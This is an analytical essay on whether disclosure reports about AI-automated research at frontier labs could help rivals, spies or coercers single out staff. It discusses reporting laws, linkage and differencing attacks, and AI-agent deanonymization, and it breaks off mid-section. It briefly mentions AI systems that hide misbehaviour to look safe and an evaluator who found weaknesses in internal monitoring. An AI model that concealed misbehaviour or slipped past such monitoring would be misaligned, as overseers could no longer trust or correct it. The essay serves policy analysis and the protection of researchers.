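# How Reports on Automated AI Research Can Expose Researchers to Recruitment or Coercion

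## Automated AI research and why reports on it can expose staff

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do part of the work of building and improving AI, from writing code to choosing which experiments to run. Developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, already work this way. Researchers, policy analysts and some developers want regular reports on how far this automation has gone. Such reports describe workplaces as well as software, so one showing that most of a company's gains came from one small team could help a rival company or a foreign intelligence service decide whom to hire, deceive or threaten.

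*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of a July 2025 workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research work between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with the engineering. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, describes how that help grew at the company. Until 2023, staff wrote the code themselves. Then they began to paste in short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps, to write and edit whole files. Agents now run code and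 delegate hours of work to other agents. The endpoint of this trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable for any developer.

### How far it has gone

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story. Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the measured work. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 explained the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels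 of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and "leads" is the level just below full autonomy. More than 90% of the work reached at least the level at which AI collaborates with people. The share that Claude led had been under 1% in February.

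The developer used its own models to grade its own work, so the 26% is best treated as a rough figure, though the trend behind it is very steep. The figure covers the whole company and doesn't identify any individual. The underlying records could, because employees produced many of them while doing their jobs. A company that can sort 15,000 tasks by type could probably also sort them by team.

An outside estimate supports this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the benchmark analysis, and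 drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

### Why outsiders want reports

One reason is that governments and the public may have little time to respond to automated AI research. Toner and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI research speeds up enormously inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to act in the world. At the time of the workshop, outsiders learned about automation almost entirely from what the companies chose to release. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic accepts the point, at least in principle, and argues that the public needs more information while the world considers slowing development. The company also says it plans to embed independent evaluators with access to internal data.

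Access to a company's unpublished information can change what evaluators conclude. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and much other unpublished data.

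People also want to know whether safety work is keeping up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure, since a system that hides its misbehaviour can look like a safe one. Anthropic has published figures on computing power. KSL reports that safety received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, and 12% of the portion used for research that AI itself carried out. These figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. They are also a poor guide to effort, since safety research often needs much less computing power than training a large model. It would be better to compare how much AI speeds up safety researchers with how much it speeds up everyone else,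 but a developer cannot publish that comparison without revealing something about each team.

Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Estimating this gap also requires knowing what the people involved are doing. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the working hours of interactive AI agents outnumbered those of employees 6 to 1. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Such figures, which come from observing employees, give the public important information about whether humans can follow the work.

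It is less clear how much detail the public needs. Toner and colleagues report that workshop participants who expected explosive progress and those who expected a plateau could each explain away contrary evidence, so new data may not settle their argument. The participants still thought the data was worth collecting, which seems right, but this supports steady, comparable measurements more than it supports the most detailed breakdown possible.

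People already disagree about how much detail these reports should include, but so far mainly for reasons other than staff safety. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a newsletter commentary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that the material was highly sensitive but wished for fewer redactions and suggested that Congress should demand the full version. Neither was arguing about employee safety. Chan and colleagues come closer to that concern, listing individual privacy and commercial sensitivity among the reasons to show some measurements only to auditors or key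 government officials.

### From a report to a person

For a report to bring about the harm in question, four things have to happen in order:

1. The report singles out a team.
2. An outsider links that team to names.
3. Someone approaches one or more of those people.
4. The approach succeeds.

Suppose a developer publishes the productivity gain from AI for each of its teams, and a team of nine shows twice the gain of any other. A reader notices this and compares the team's description with author lists and job profiles to find a few people who are probably on it. A recruiter or a stranger offering consulting work then writes to them, and one team member accepts.

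The chance that all four steps happen is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier steps have happened. If each chance were one half, for illustration, the product would be one sixteenth, or about 6%. Even this overstates the report's contribution, because the outsider might have found the same people without it. If a rival already had a 5% chance of hiring from that team and the report raised it to 6%, the report would add only one percentage point. An increase that small hardly matters for a job offer, but it might for a threat against someone's family.

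The first step fails when the published numbers are too coarse, as the 26% is, or when only an auditor receives the detailed version and keeps it secret. The second fails when a team is large, or when people have changed jobs since the developer gathered the data. Automation may make the second step easier. Chan and colleagues warn that it could leave a handful of humans making decisions that many once shared, and a handful of people is easier to identify than a department. The outsider may also identify the wrong people, in which case the recruiter fails but someone may still receive threats over a colleague's work.

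At the third step, the outsider may have better options, such as breaking into the company's computers or hiring someone who is already famous. An approach can also fail because the person refuses, reports it to the company's security staff, or knows nothing useful.

### Hiring, covert recruitment and coercion

People who approach researchers have different goals. A rival company wants to hire the researcher, and offers money, a title and perhaps more computing power. This is usually legal, and California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, voids most agreements that would keep an employee from joining a competitor. The researcher usually benefits, while the old employer loses a colleague and that person's know-how, though the files and code have to stay behind. The rival needs only a rough idea of who is good, because an interview will easily correct a mistake. Corporate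 recruiters therefore get more direct use from a report on productive teams than anyone else who might read it.

An intelligence service that recruits covertly wants a source, often one who stays in the job. Under US law, a person who takes valuable confidential business information for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner commits trade-secret theft. If the person intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or its agent or instrumentality, the crime is economic espionage. The theft harms the developer and possibly the security of its country. It also harms the recruit, who risks prison and may not have understood at first who was paying. Before making a serious proposal, the service has to learn what the person can access, what might motivate them (money, a grievance, loyalty, vanity), and whether they are likely to report the contact, because a mistake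 can expose the whole operation. A figure for a team's productivity provides almost none of this information, although it may help the service decide where to start looking.

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening them, their relatives or their interests. The researcher is the first victim, and relatives may be victims too, even if no secret is leaked. Making such threats is generally a crime whatever the target does in response. The coercer needs some hold over the person, such as family within reach of a hostile government, a debt or a private embarrassment. A report on automated research is unlikely to reveal one, but it could help the coercer choose whose private life to look into.

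Real cases can cross these boundaries. A company may openly hire someone who brings stolen files along. A state-backed talent-recruitment programme, which offers experts money, posts or facilities abroad, may advertise publicly and later ask for secrets. The distinctions still matter for judging evidence, because proof that companies poach well-known researchers does not show that spies pick their sources in the same way.

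### Prominence and access

Outsiders can recognise a prominent researcher from papers, talks, prizes or a large online following. A researcher with access can open what an adversary wants, such as the code, the training data, unpublished results or the model itself. Prominence and access often belong to different people. A researcher famous for a ten-year-old paper may have no part in the current model, while an engineer unknown outside the company may hold the passwords to the machines that train it. The Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets was little known to the public.

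A rival looking for talent can rely largely on prominence, since reputation is a fair if imperfect guide to skill. A spy needs someone with access. Someone who wants to frighten or punish may not need a target with either skill or access, only a person whose name seems to represent the work. Team-level productivity figures measure contribution, so an outsider has to guess at skill and access from them. That guess could be badly wrong. A team might report a large gain because its tasks were easy to automate, in which case its members may be neither unusually skilled nor unusually likely to have valuable access.

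The evidence on this is mostly indirect, because detailed reports on automated AI research are very new and people who recruit in secret or make threats seldom explain how they chose their targets. Most of it comes from related cases, such as open hiring by rival companies, official warnings, prosecutions of insiders and the treatment of nuclear scientists, each of which only partly resembles the AI case.

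## What reporting rules and proposals would reveal about teams

A report can single out a team only if it includes team-level information. Some researchers have proposed including it. Existing AI reporting laws require much less, and most of the information they require about internal use goes to officials in confidence. But developers have published their researchers' names for years, often with a description of what each person worked on, though no AI law required it.

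### Headcount, productivity and time

The most detailed proposal comes from Chan and colleagues, who set out 14 metrics for tracking automated AI research and rate how sensitive the information for each would be, giving reasons. Three of the metrics deal directly with staff.

The headcount metric, number 11, covers how many AI researchers a developer has, how senior they are and how widely their performance varies. Chan and colleagues want the headcount split by team, for example into trust and safety and pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. They leave out business, marketing and legal staff, and people who build products on top of existing models. They suggest measuring performance by the share of their goals that researchers meet, adjusted for difficulty, the number of code commits (saved changes to a program) they make, their salaries, or how much computing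 power they may use.

Tracking headcount and gaps in researchers' performance is meant to help detect automation by its effects on the workforce. A shrinking headcount could mean that a few researchers with AI assistance now do what many did before, and it could also leave too few people to check the work. A widening gap between the strongest and weakest performers could mean that AI tools greatly increase the output of those who use them well. Both signals are ambiguous. Headcount also depends on funding and the job market, and it may rise as automation advances, because human work becomes more valuable while some tasks still require it.

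Outsiders could learn different things from each measure of performance. A rival could use salaries to estimate what it has to offer. Compute budgets would show how managers divide a scarce resource, which is probably a better guide to influence than commits, since anyone with enough coding agents can produce many of them. Chan and colleagues doubt such measures even for their intended purpose, because targets may miss the most important contributions, credit is hard to assign in joint work, and a long unproductive stretch may come just before a breakthrough. A recruiter who relied on these numbers could easily pursue the wrong people.

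Chan and colleagues ask for headcount by team, but they don't specify whether the performance figures should also be broken down by team. A single distribution for the whole company would show whether the gap between researchers is widening, but a distribution of compute budgets within a team of six would come close to ranking its members.

They rate the sensitivity of this metric as moderate to high. They write that publishing salaries could invite public criticism or create "uncomfortable social dynamics between employees", and that publishing goals could reveal research strategy. They don't mention recruitment by rivals, approaches by intelligence services or threats. They note that outsiders can already learn about headcount and hiring trends from LinkedIn and similar sources, and they encourage third parties to make such estimates. This is a fair reason to worry less about headcount,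 but it doesn't apply to performance. People seldom post their performance on their profiles in any comparable form, so outsiders would learn more from the performance figures.

Metric 6 is a regular survey in which researchers would estimate how much AI speeds up each kind of task, how many hours a week it saves them, and how far it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Comparing answers across teams, such as safety and pre-training, could show whether safety work is keeping up. Chan and colleagues rate the survey's sensitivity as low because the answers are subjective and competitors would learn little from them. They expect some companies to publish good results voluntarily, to help with recruiting and marketing.

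That rating seems right for a company-wide average but is harder to accept for a comparison between teams. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people may overestimate the benefit of a new tool, or underestimate it once they are used to it. But even an inaccurate figure can draw attention to a team.

Metric 8 would track how researchers divide their time between activities such as writing code, designing experiments, sitting in meetings and reviewing AI output. Software would record this, perhaps with an AI system classifying what is on their screens, and the developer would report the mean and median share of time for each activity across all its researchers. Chan and colleagues rate this metric low to moderate, depending on how narrow the categories are, because a detailed breakdown could expose strategic priorities or weaknesses. They add that the software could raise privacy concerns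 among employees.

The published averages would not identify anyone in a company with hundreds of researchers, but the records behind them could. A log of what each researcher had on screen could show who works on what and, more usefully to a spy, who has access to which systems. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could build the time-tracking tools, and that companies could pay outsiders to run staff surveys to a common standard. This would make the results easier to compare and trust, but a second organisation might then hold data about identifiable people.

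The ratings mostly measure harm to the company. The highest ratings go to AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the distribution of computing power, because both reveal strategy or resources. Lists of what AI systems may do without human approval get moderate to high ratings, partly because they could expose security weaknesses. Employees figure in the ratings mainly because they might resent being monitored or learning each other's pay. A low rating therefore means that Chan and colleagues expect little commercial or reputational damage, but it doesn't show that the information is safe for staff.

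Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track these numbers, and a developer could follow that advice in full without publishing anything by team. They list the metrics best suited to confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals, as high-stakes decisions, incidents of AI subversion, computing power and its share of spending. That list does not include the headcount, survey and time metrics, which contain the most information about people.

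### Access to internal models

A second proposal, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), contains a table of questions about the models that developers use for sensitive internal work, including AI research, generating training data and maintaining core infrastructure. The table has four parts, covering capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. One governance question is who can use the models, and developers would answer it by giving the approximate number of employees with access, their seniority and any tiers of access.

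Charnock and colleagues want this information so that outsiders can judge insider risk and see whether a few people control very powerful systems. A hostile reader could use it to learn whether access is common or rare, and at what level of the company to look for it. How much that helps depends on how many people have access. Charnock and colleagues say Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model for 24 hours before deploying it widely inside the company. A count taken during those 24 hours might describe a small group, while one taken a month later might cover most of the technical staff.

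They advise developers to keep details of which employees have access out of public reports and share them only with trusted third parties and regulators through secure channels. This is the closest either proposal comes to protecting individuals. Their reasons for caution about governance disclosures are still mainly institutional. A company might look bad, avoid examining its own practices too closely, or use a competitor's weaker rules to excuse its own. They don't discuss what could happen to an employee whose access became known.

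The access question is also not among the four disclosures they would put first. Those cover the model behaviours a company monitors, how its internal models differ from public ones, the safety measures in place, and the proportion of training pipeline changes that a human expert reviews. The last touches on staff, since the reviewers have access that a spy would want, but a percentage and a description of the method reveal little about who they are. Charnock and colleagues propose a new report at least every 90 days. Frequent reports would help overseers, but successive counts of a small group that changes by one or two people each quarter can reveal more than any single count.

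Company-wide trends would expose staff much less. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, want developers to publish how the employment of human research staff is changing, how often people review each type of task they delegate to AI, and what AI researchers think of the process. A staffing trend with no breakdown by team would be almost useless to a recruiter. Researchers' impressions need more care, because a remark about an unusual project can identify the person who made it even if the report omits their name.

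Fist and colleagues generally favour public disclosure, but oppose a legal mandate for this kind of information. They consider the commercial and geopolitical concerns manageable because leading companies in the United States and China probably already know most of the general technical facts. Fist and colleagues would still withhold some details of new breakthroughs. They separately recommend that intelligence agencies do more to counter foreign threats to US AI companies, but don't ask whether the published information could help someone choose an employee to approach.

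### What the laws require

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The full reporting duties are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online collection of AI policy documents. The heaviest apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's equivalent is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

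In the European Union, the main document is the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose working groups were chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Following it is optional. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that a company may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act against these models since August 2026.

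| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Description of how the model is used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate models |
| Timing | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the state office accepts | As part of the model report |
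| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Team-level data in this duty | None | None | None specified |
| Staff names in this duty | None | None, but a separate filing names three contacts | None specified |

The summaries in the two American laws concern catastrophe, which both laws define as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few listed ways, such as helping to create a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Assessing this risk rarely requires comparing how fast teams work. A developer might describe its staff to explain how people supervise internal models, but neither law requires a headcount. Fist and colleagues conclude that neither law requires any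 disclosure specific to automated AI research.

Under the law's text in AGORA, California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) may also share the summaries only with personnel who have a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Developers send them through a secure portal that also takes reports of critical safety incidents, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes. The law lists four items for an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use. It doesn't require the name of anyone working on the model, but a careless description could include one.

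Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. The report they publish with each new model must give a way to contact the company, but this can be a general address. Both state laws allow developers to redact published documents for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety.

New York differs from California on names. The New York State Senate text requires each large developer to file a disclosure statement with names and contact details for a main, a second and a third contact, who answer official enquiries. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without the contacts' details. These contacts may well be lawyers or compliance staff who do no research. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or has done so in the past five years.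 That could include founders, though most founders of large AI companies are already well known.

Under New York's rules, the state office may share summaries with other government bodies, where they remain exempt from disclosure under the state's public-records law. It may also consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides these would serve safety and transparency. The office could therefore require team-level reporting through regulation, without a new law, although nothing in the act points to such a plan.

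Of the three, the EU Code addresses automated research most directly. Charnock and colleagues quote its Measure 7.1, under which a model report describes the model's use, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". A company could answer this by listing tasks without mentioning a team. The Code also covers how companies organise responsibility for risk. A company's description of this could identify senior managers, but job titles would normally be enough. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what information about internal models a developer should disclose. This vagueness protects staff for now, because a developer can comply without giving team figures, but it also leaves each developer to decide how much to include.

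Proposals in the US Congress follow a similar pattern. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. It would require that the federal government receive confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use and, within 72 hours, reports of critical incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a June bill, would cover an internal model that shows, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI research. Both bills focus on the model and its risks, and the duties that Fist and colleagues describe include no breakdown of staff.

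### What developers publish unasked

Companies already publish some of the survey data that Chan and colleagues want. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released with the model in November 2025, includes an internal survey on whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher, as Chan and colleagues note. Anthropic later reported that its staff became four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview, according to Charnock and colleagues. Both results are for groups of staff, with no individuals named.

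Developers' own safety policies give them a reason to keep collecting data on staff productivity. OpenAI's policy sets a warning level for models that would help as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineering assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The company would probably have to study its researchers to tell whether a model had reached that level. As models improve, published safety documents will probably discuss staff productivity more often, and developers will be more tempted to break it down by team.

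Research papers expose people much more directly. The bibliography of Chan and colleagues names all 51 people who wrote Anthropic's 2022 paper *Constitutional AI*, which described a way to train a model using written principles and feedback from AI. It also names the 12 people who wrote the paper on MLE-bench, OpenAI's test of how well AI agents do machine-learning engineering. That second list reveals more about who worked on measuring automated AI research than any filing under SB 53 would.

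Technical reports on major models can be even more specific. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and how the company built its dataset, citing competition and safety. But it listed contributors by area of work, including pre-training and reinforcement learning, and marked who had led particular parts, such as supercomputing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, put an asterisk beside the names of people who had since left the team. This helps readers, but it also lets recruiters rule out people who no longer work there.

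Posts about new models can also identify researchers and their roles. When OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model in 2024, it published a credits page that listed leaders and "foundational" contributors separately from the rest. Other posts identify a team without naming its members. For example, OpenAI has described the functions of its Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams when explaining how it handles warnings about its internal agents. Reports can also identify outside evaluators. METR published an account naming a staff member who spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several.

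This openness about people contrasts with a decline in openness about technology. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The size of the fall is uncertain because the researchers changed many of their criteria and added new companies between the two editions, but they also found cases in which a company had stopped disclosing something it used to publish. Contributor lists have survived because researchers want credit for their work, and companies that give it find hiring easier.

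In securities filings, US companies that sell shares to the public usually warn investors that they depend on key staff, and sometimes identify them. Google's 2004 prospectus warned that losing its chief executive or either founder could prevent it from carrying out its strategy. Such warnings mostly concern executives, who are public figures anyway. But Item 401(c) of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-K also requires companies to identify certain significant employees who are not executives, such as research scientists. Companies that already file regular public reports are largely exempt, so the rule matters mainly when a company first sells shares to the public. Although the rule is meant to inform investors, it comes closer to requiring the names of important AI researchers than SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU measure on internal use.

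Voluntary disclosure reveals many more names than the AI reporting laws do, so anyone worried about exposure would do well to look at credit pages before quarterly summaries. A contributor list usually covers finished work, may include hundreds of people, and seldom shows whose contribution mattered most unless it marks the leaders. Researchers also benefit from being listed, and some can ask to be left off. A published productivity figure for a team would be current and would show how the team ranks against others, and its members would have little say in whether it appeared. The figure would contain no names, but a reader might be able to find them in the contributor lists.

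## How an outsider gets from a team to a name, and what the name is worth

Linkage means combining a report with other sources, such as credits pages or job profiles, to work out who is meant. It can work even when each source looks harmless by itself.

In the late 1990s, the agency that insured Massachusetts state employees gave researchers records of the employees' hospital visits, after removing names, addresses and Social Security numbers. Governor William Weld had assured the public that patients' privacy was safe. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, bought voter registration records for a small fee and looked up Weld's postcode, date of birth and sex. Only one hospital record matched all three. Sweeney later estimated that these three facts single out 87% of the US population. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites that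 estimate and a later case in which two computer scientists matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb.

### The mosaic theory

Lawyers and intelligence officers call a broader version of this idea the mosaic theory. FreeGovInfo's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"* reproduces the legal scholar David Pozen's 2005 definition, under which items of information with little or no use separately can become significant in combination.

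The US Supreme Court applied the theory to researchers in *CIA v. Sims* in 1985. Requesters had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask who had worked on MKULTRA, the CIA's Cold War research into brainwashing and interrogation. According to *Sims v. Central Intelligence Agency*, an earlier appeals court decision in the same dispute, 59 of the 80 institutions involved agreed to disclosure. The CIA released their names but withheld the names of the other 21 institutions and all 185 researchers. The Supreme Court allowed the agency to keep both groups secret. It reasoned that an observer who knew about the project and learned that a certain institution had taken part could "often deduce the identities of the individual researchers".

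The deduction is plausible because the files listed little more than two researchers per institution. But a university may employ hundreds of scientists, and the observer would still need to know which of them worked in the right field. The Court deferred to the CIA's director, on the grounds that he knew the full context and judges did not. It didn't test whether an observer could make the deduction.

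The theory's critics object mainly to this kind of deference. Pozen accepted that the theory was essentially valid but argued that the government had applied it in ways nobody could disprove. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, similarly distinguishes the theory as a description of the world, which few people dispute, from its more usual use as an argument. An AI developer that disliked disclosure could claim that almost any figure might complete somebody's mosaic. A more useful claim would specify which other sources the outsider has and how many people would still fit after the outsider combined them.

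### What AI has done to the cost of linkage

Linking an anonymous interview to a person used to take a skilled investigator hours. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews with professionals about using AI at work, 125 of them with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available AI tools to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works. Lermen and colleagues then ran an AI agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. In their experiments, the agent cost $1 to $4 per person.

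These rates don't apply to people in general. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 interviews and verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The two earlier experiments had focused on scientists who described specific projects, which are easy to search for once published. Nobody outside Anthropic has the participants' true identities, so in all three studies people had to judge whether a match was correct. To get around this, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had disclosed their identities online. The best AI systems correctly named just under half of them. That rate probably overstates the danger to someone who keeps a low profile.

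Many AI researchers publish, so they are closer to the scientists than to the average participant. The interviews also resemble the staff surveys that Chan and colleagues propose. A developer might expose more by publishing comments from such a survey than by publishing only the scores.

A one-line description of a team contains far fewer clues than an interview, but the reader already knows the employer. Lermen and colleagues explain that matching is easier when there are fewer candidates and when the right person is more likely to be among them, and knowing the employer helps with both. Mistakes would still be common. Two of the agent's 11 names appeared to be wrong, and at that rate about one person in a list of six would have had nothing to do with the work.

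### A team of eight among 1,500 researchers

Suppose a developer with 1,500 researchers publishes a report crediting a team of eight with most of an improvement in training efficiency. Before the report, an outsider knew only that the people responsible were among the 1,500. If the outsider can now find out who is on the team, the pool shrinks from 1,500 people to eight, a factor of 187.5.

Information theorists measure such reductions in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. A factor of 187.5 is about 7.6 bits. Picking out one person from 1,500 takes about 10.6 bits, which leaves three bits still needed to pick one person from the remaining eight.

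That figure is close to a worst case because it is based on an outsider who began with no idea who mattered and then obtained a complete list of the team. An outsider usually starts with some knowledge and ends with an incomplete list.

Suppose instead that the outsider has already used papers and job profiles to draw up a shortlist of 60 promising researchers. Six of the eight team members have public profiles and are on the shortlist, while the other two have neither a profile nor a place on it. The outsider has time to approach 20 people.

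Without the report, the outsider has no reason to prefer one name to another and picks 20 of the 60 at random. On average, the outsider reaches 20 × 6/60 = 2 of the six team members on the list. The chance of missing all six is about 8%, and the chance of reaching all six is below 0.1%. With the report, the outsider can compare the team's description with the 60 profiles, approach the best matches first and reach all six.

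The matching doesn't have to be perfect. Twenty approaches will reach all six as long as the description fits no more than 20 people on the shortlist. If it fits more, the advantage shrinks:

| People on the shortlist who fit the description, including the six | Team members reached with 20 approaches, on average |
|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 6 |
| 30 | 4 |
| 40 | 3 |
| 60 | 2 |

A vague team name such as "research engineering" might fit nearly everyone, in which case the report would hardly help the outsider. It would also add little if the six were already at the top of the outsider's shortlist.

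The limit of 20 approaches matters just as much. A corporate recruiter who can write to all 60 people will reach the six without any report. An intelligence service gains more from a precise match, because anyone it contacts may tell the company's security staff. If each person independently had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one warning would be 64% with 20 contacts and 26% with six.

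Most people will turn down an approach. If one in 20 accepted, the report would triple the expected number of recruits on the team, from 0.1 to 0.3, but the most likely outcome with or without the report is that nobody accepts.

In this example, public profiles narrow the search more than the report does. They cut the pool by a factor of 25, from 1,500 to 60, while the report cuts it by at most a factor of ten, from 60 to six. The report doesn't lead the outsider to the two team members who have no profiles, but a colleague who accepted an offer could easily name them.

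### How two reports can expose one person

Official statisticians have dealt with similar problems for decades. *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for producers of official statistics in the UK, warns that readers may identify people by linking several sets of statistics or by subtracting one set from another. This subtraction, called differencing, can reveal a figure that neither set contains.

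Suppose a team of eight averages 10 on some performance index. By the next report, one person has left and the remaining seven average 8. The team's scores total 8 × 10 = 80 in the first report and 7 × 8 = 56 in the second. If the seven who stayed scored the same both times, the person who left must have scored 80 − 56 = 24, three times the average of the others. An outsider can often find that person's name from a job profile that shows the departure.

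This result assumes that the other seven people's average score stayed the same between the reports. Each point of change in that average shifts the estimate by seven points. The leaver scored 17 if the seven averaged 9 before the departure and 8 after it, or 31 if they rose from 7 to 8. Losing an outstanding colleague could easily reduce everyone else's output, so 24 may well be too high.

Rounding adds more doubt. If both averages are rounded to the nearest whole number, the person who left could have scored anything from about 16.5 to 31.5, even if the other seven colleagues' scores stayed the same. The reader would still learn that this person was far above average, which may be all a recruiter wants to know.

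A large team gives much better protection. If a team of 100 has an average of 10 and someone who scored 24 leaves, the average falls only to 9.86. Reports from before and after the departure would both give 10 if they rounded to a whole number.

The same subtraction works when somebody joins. If seven people averaging 8 become eight averaging 10, and the original seven haven't changed, the newcomer scored 24. This case should worry a developer more, because the newcomer still has access to its systems. The subtraction also works within a single quarter if one document covers all research staff and another covers all but one small team. Anyone with both averages and both headcounts can work out that team's average.

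There is no agreed minimum size for a safe group. *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* describes an early-2000s analysis of randomly generated data at the UK's Office for National Statistics, in which the opportunities for differencing fell very quickly once groups had more than five or six members. Ten has since become the most popular threshold for research outputs, though nobody has made a firm statistical case for it. A team of eight falls between these numbers, and a developer that withheld figures for groups below ten would have published neither average in the example. A team with one exceptional member may need more protection than the analysis of random data would indicate, since the Government Analysis Function also warns that readers can estimate one contributor's value when it dominates a total.

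Old and unreliable figures are less revealing. In its guidance on administrative data, the Government Analysis Function says that a population changes over time and that poor data quality leaves an intruder uncertain. A performance index for AI researchers would probably contain a lot of error. This would make the figure of 24 less trustworthy, but an outsider who wanted to act on it might not notice.

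### Whether automation makes researchers more valuable

An outsider who has a name still has to decide whether the person is worth approaching. One view is that automation makes each remaining researcher more valuable, because fewer people direct more work. Toner and colleagues report a small example from their workshop. An employee of a leading AI company was using internal AI tools to produce about a thousand training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks), more than he could have made by himself.

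*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), which Chan and colleagues cite in discussing headcount, offers a theory of how this could happen. It builds on a 1993 model that the economist Michael Kremer named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In such a model, the quality of a product is found by multiplying together the quality of every task, so one bad step can ruin the whole product. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when machines take over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest.

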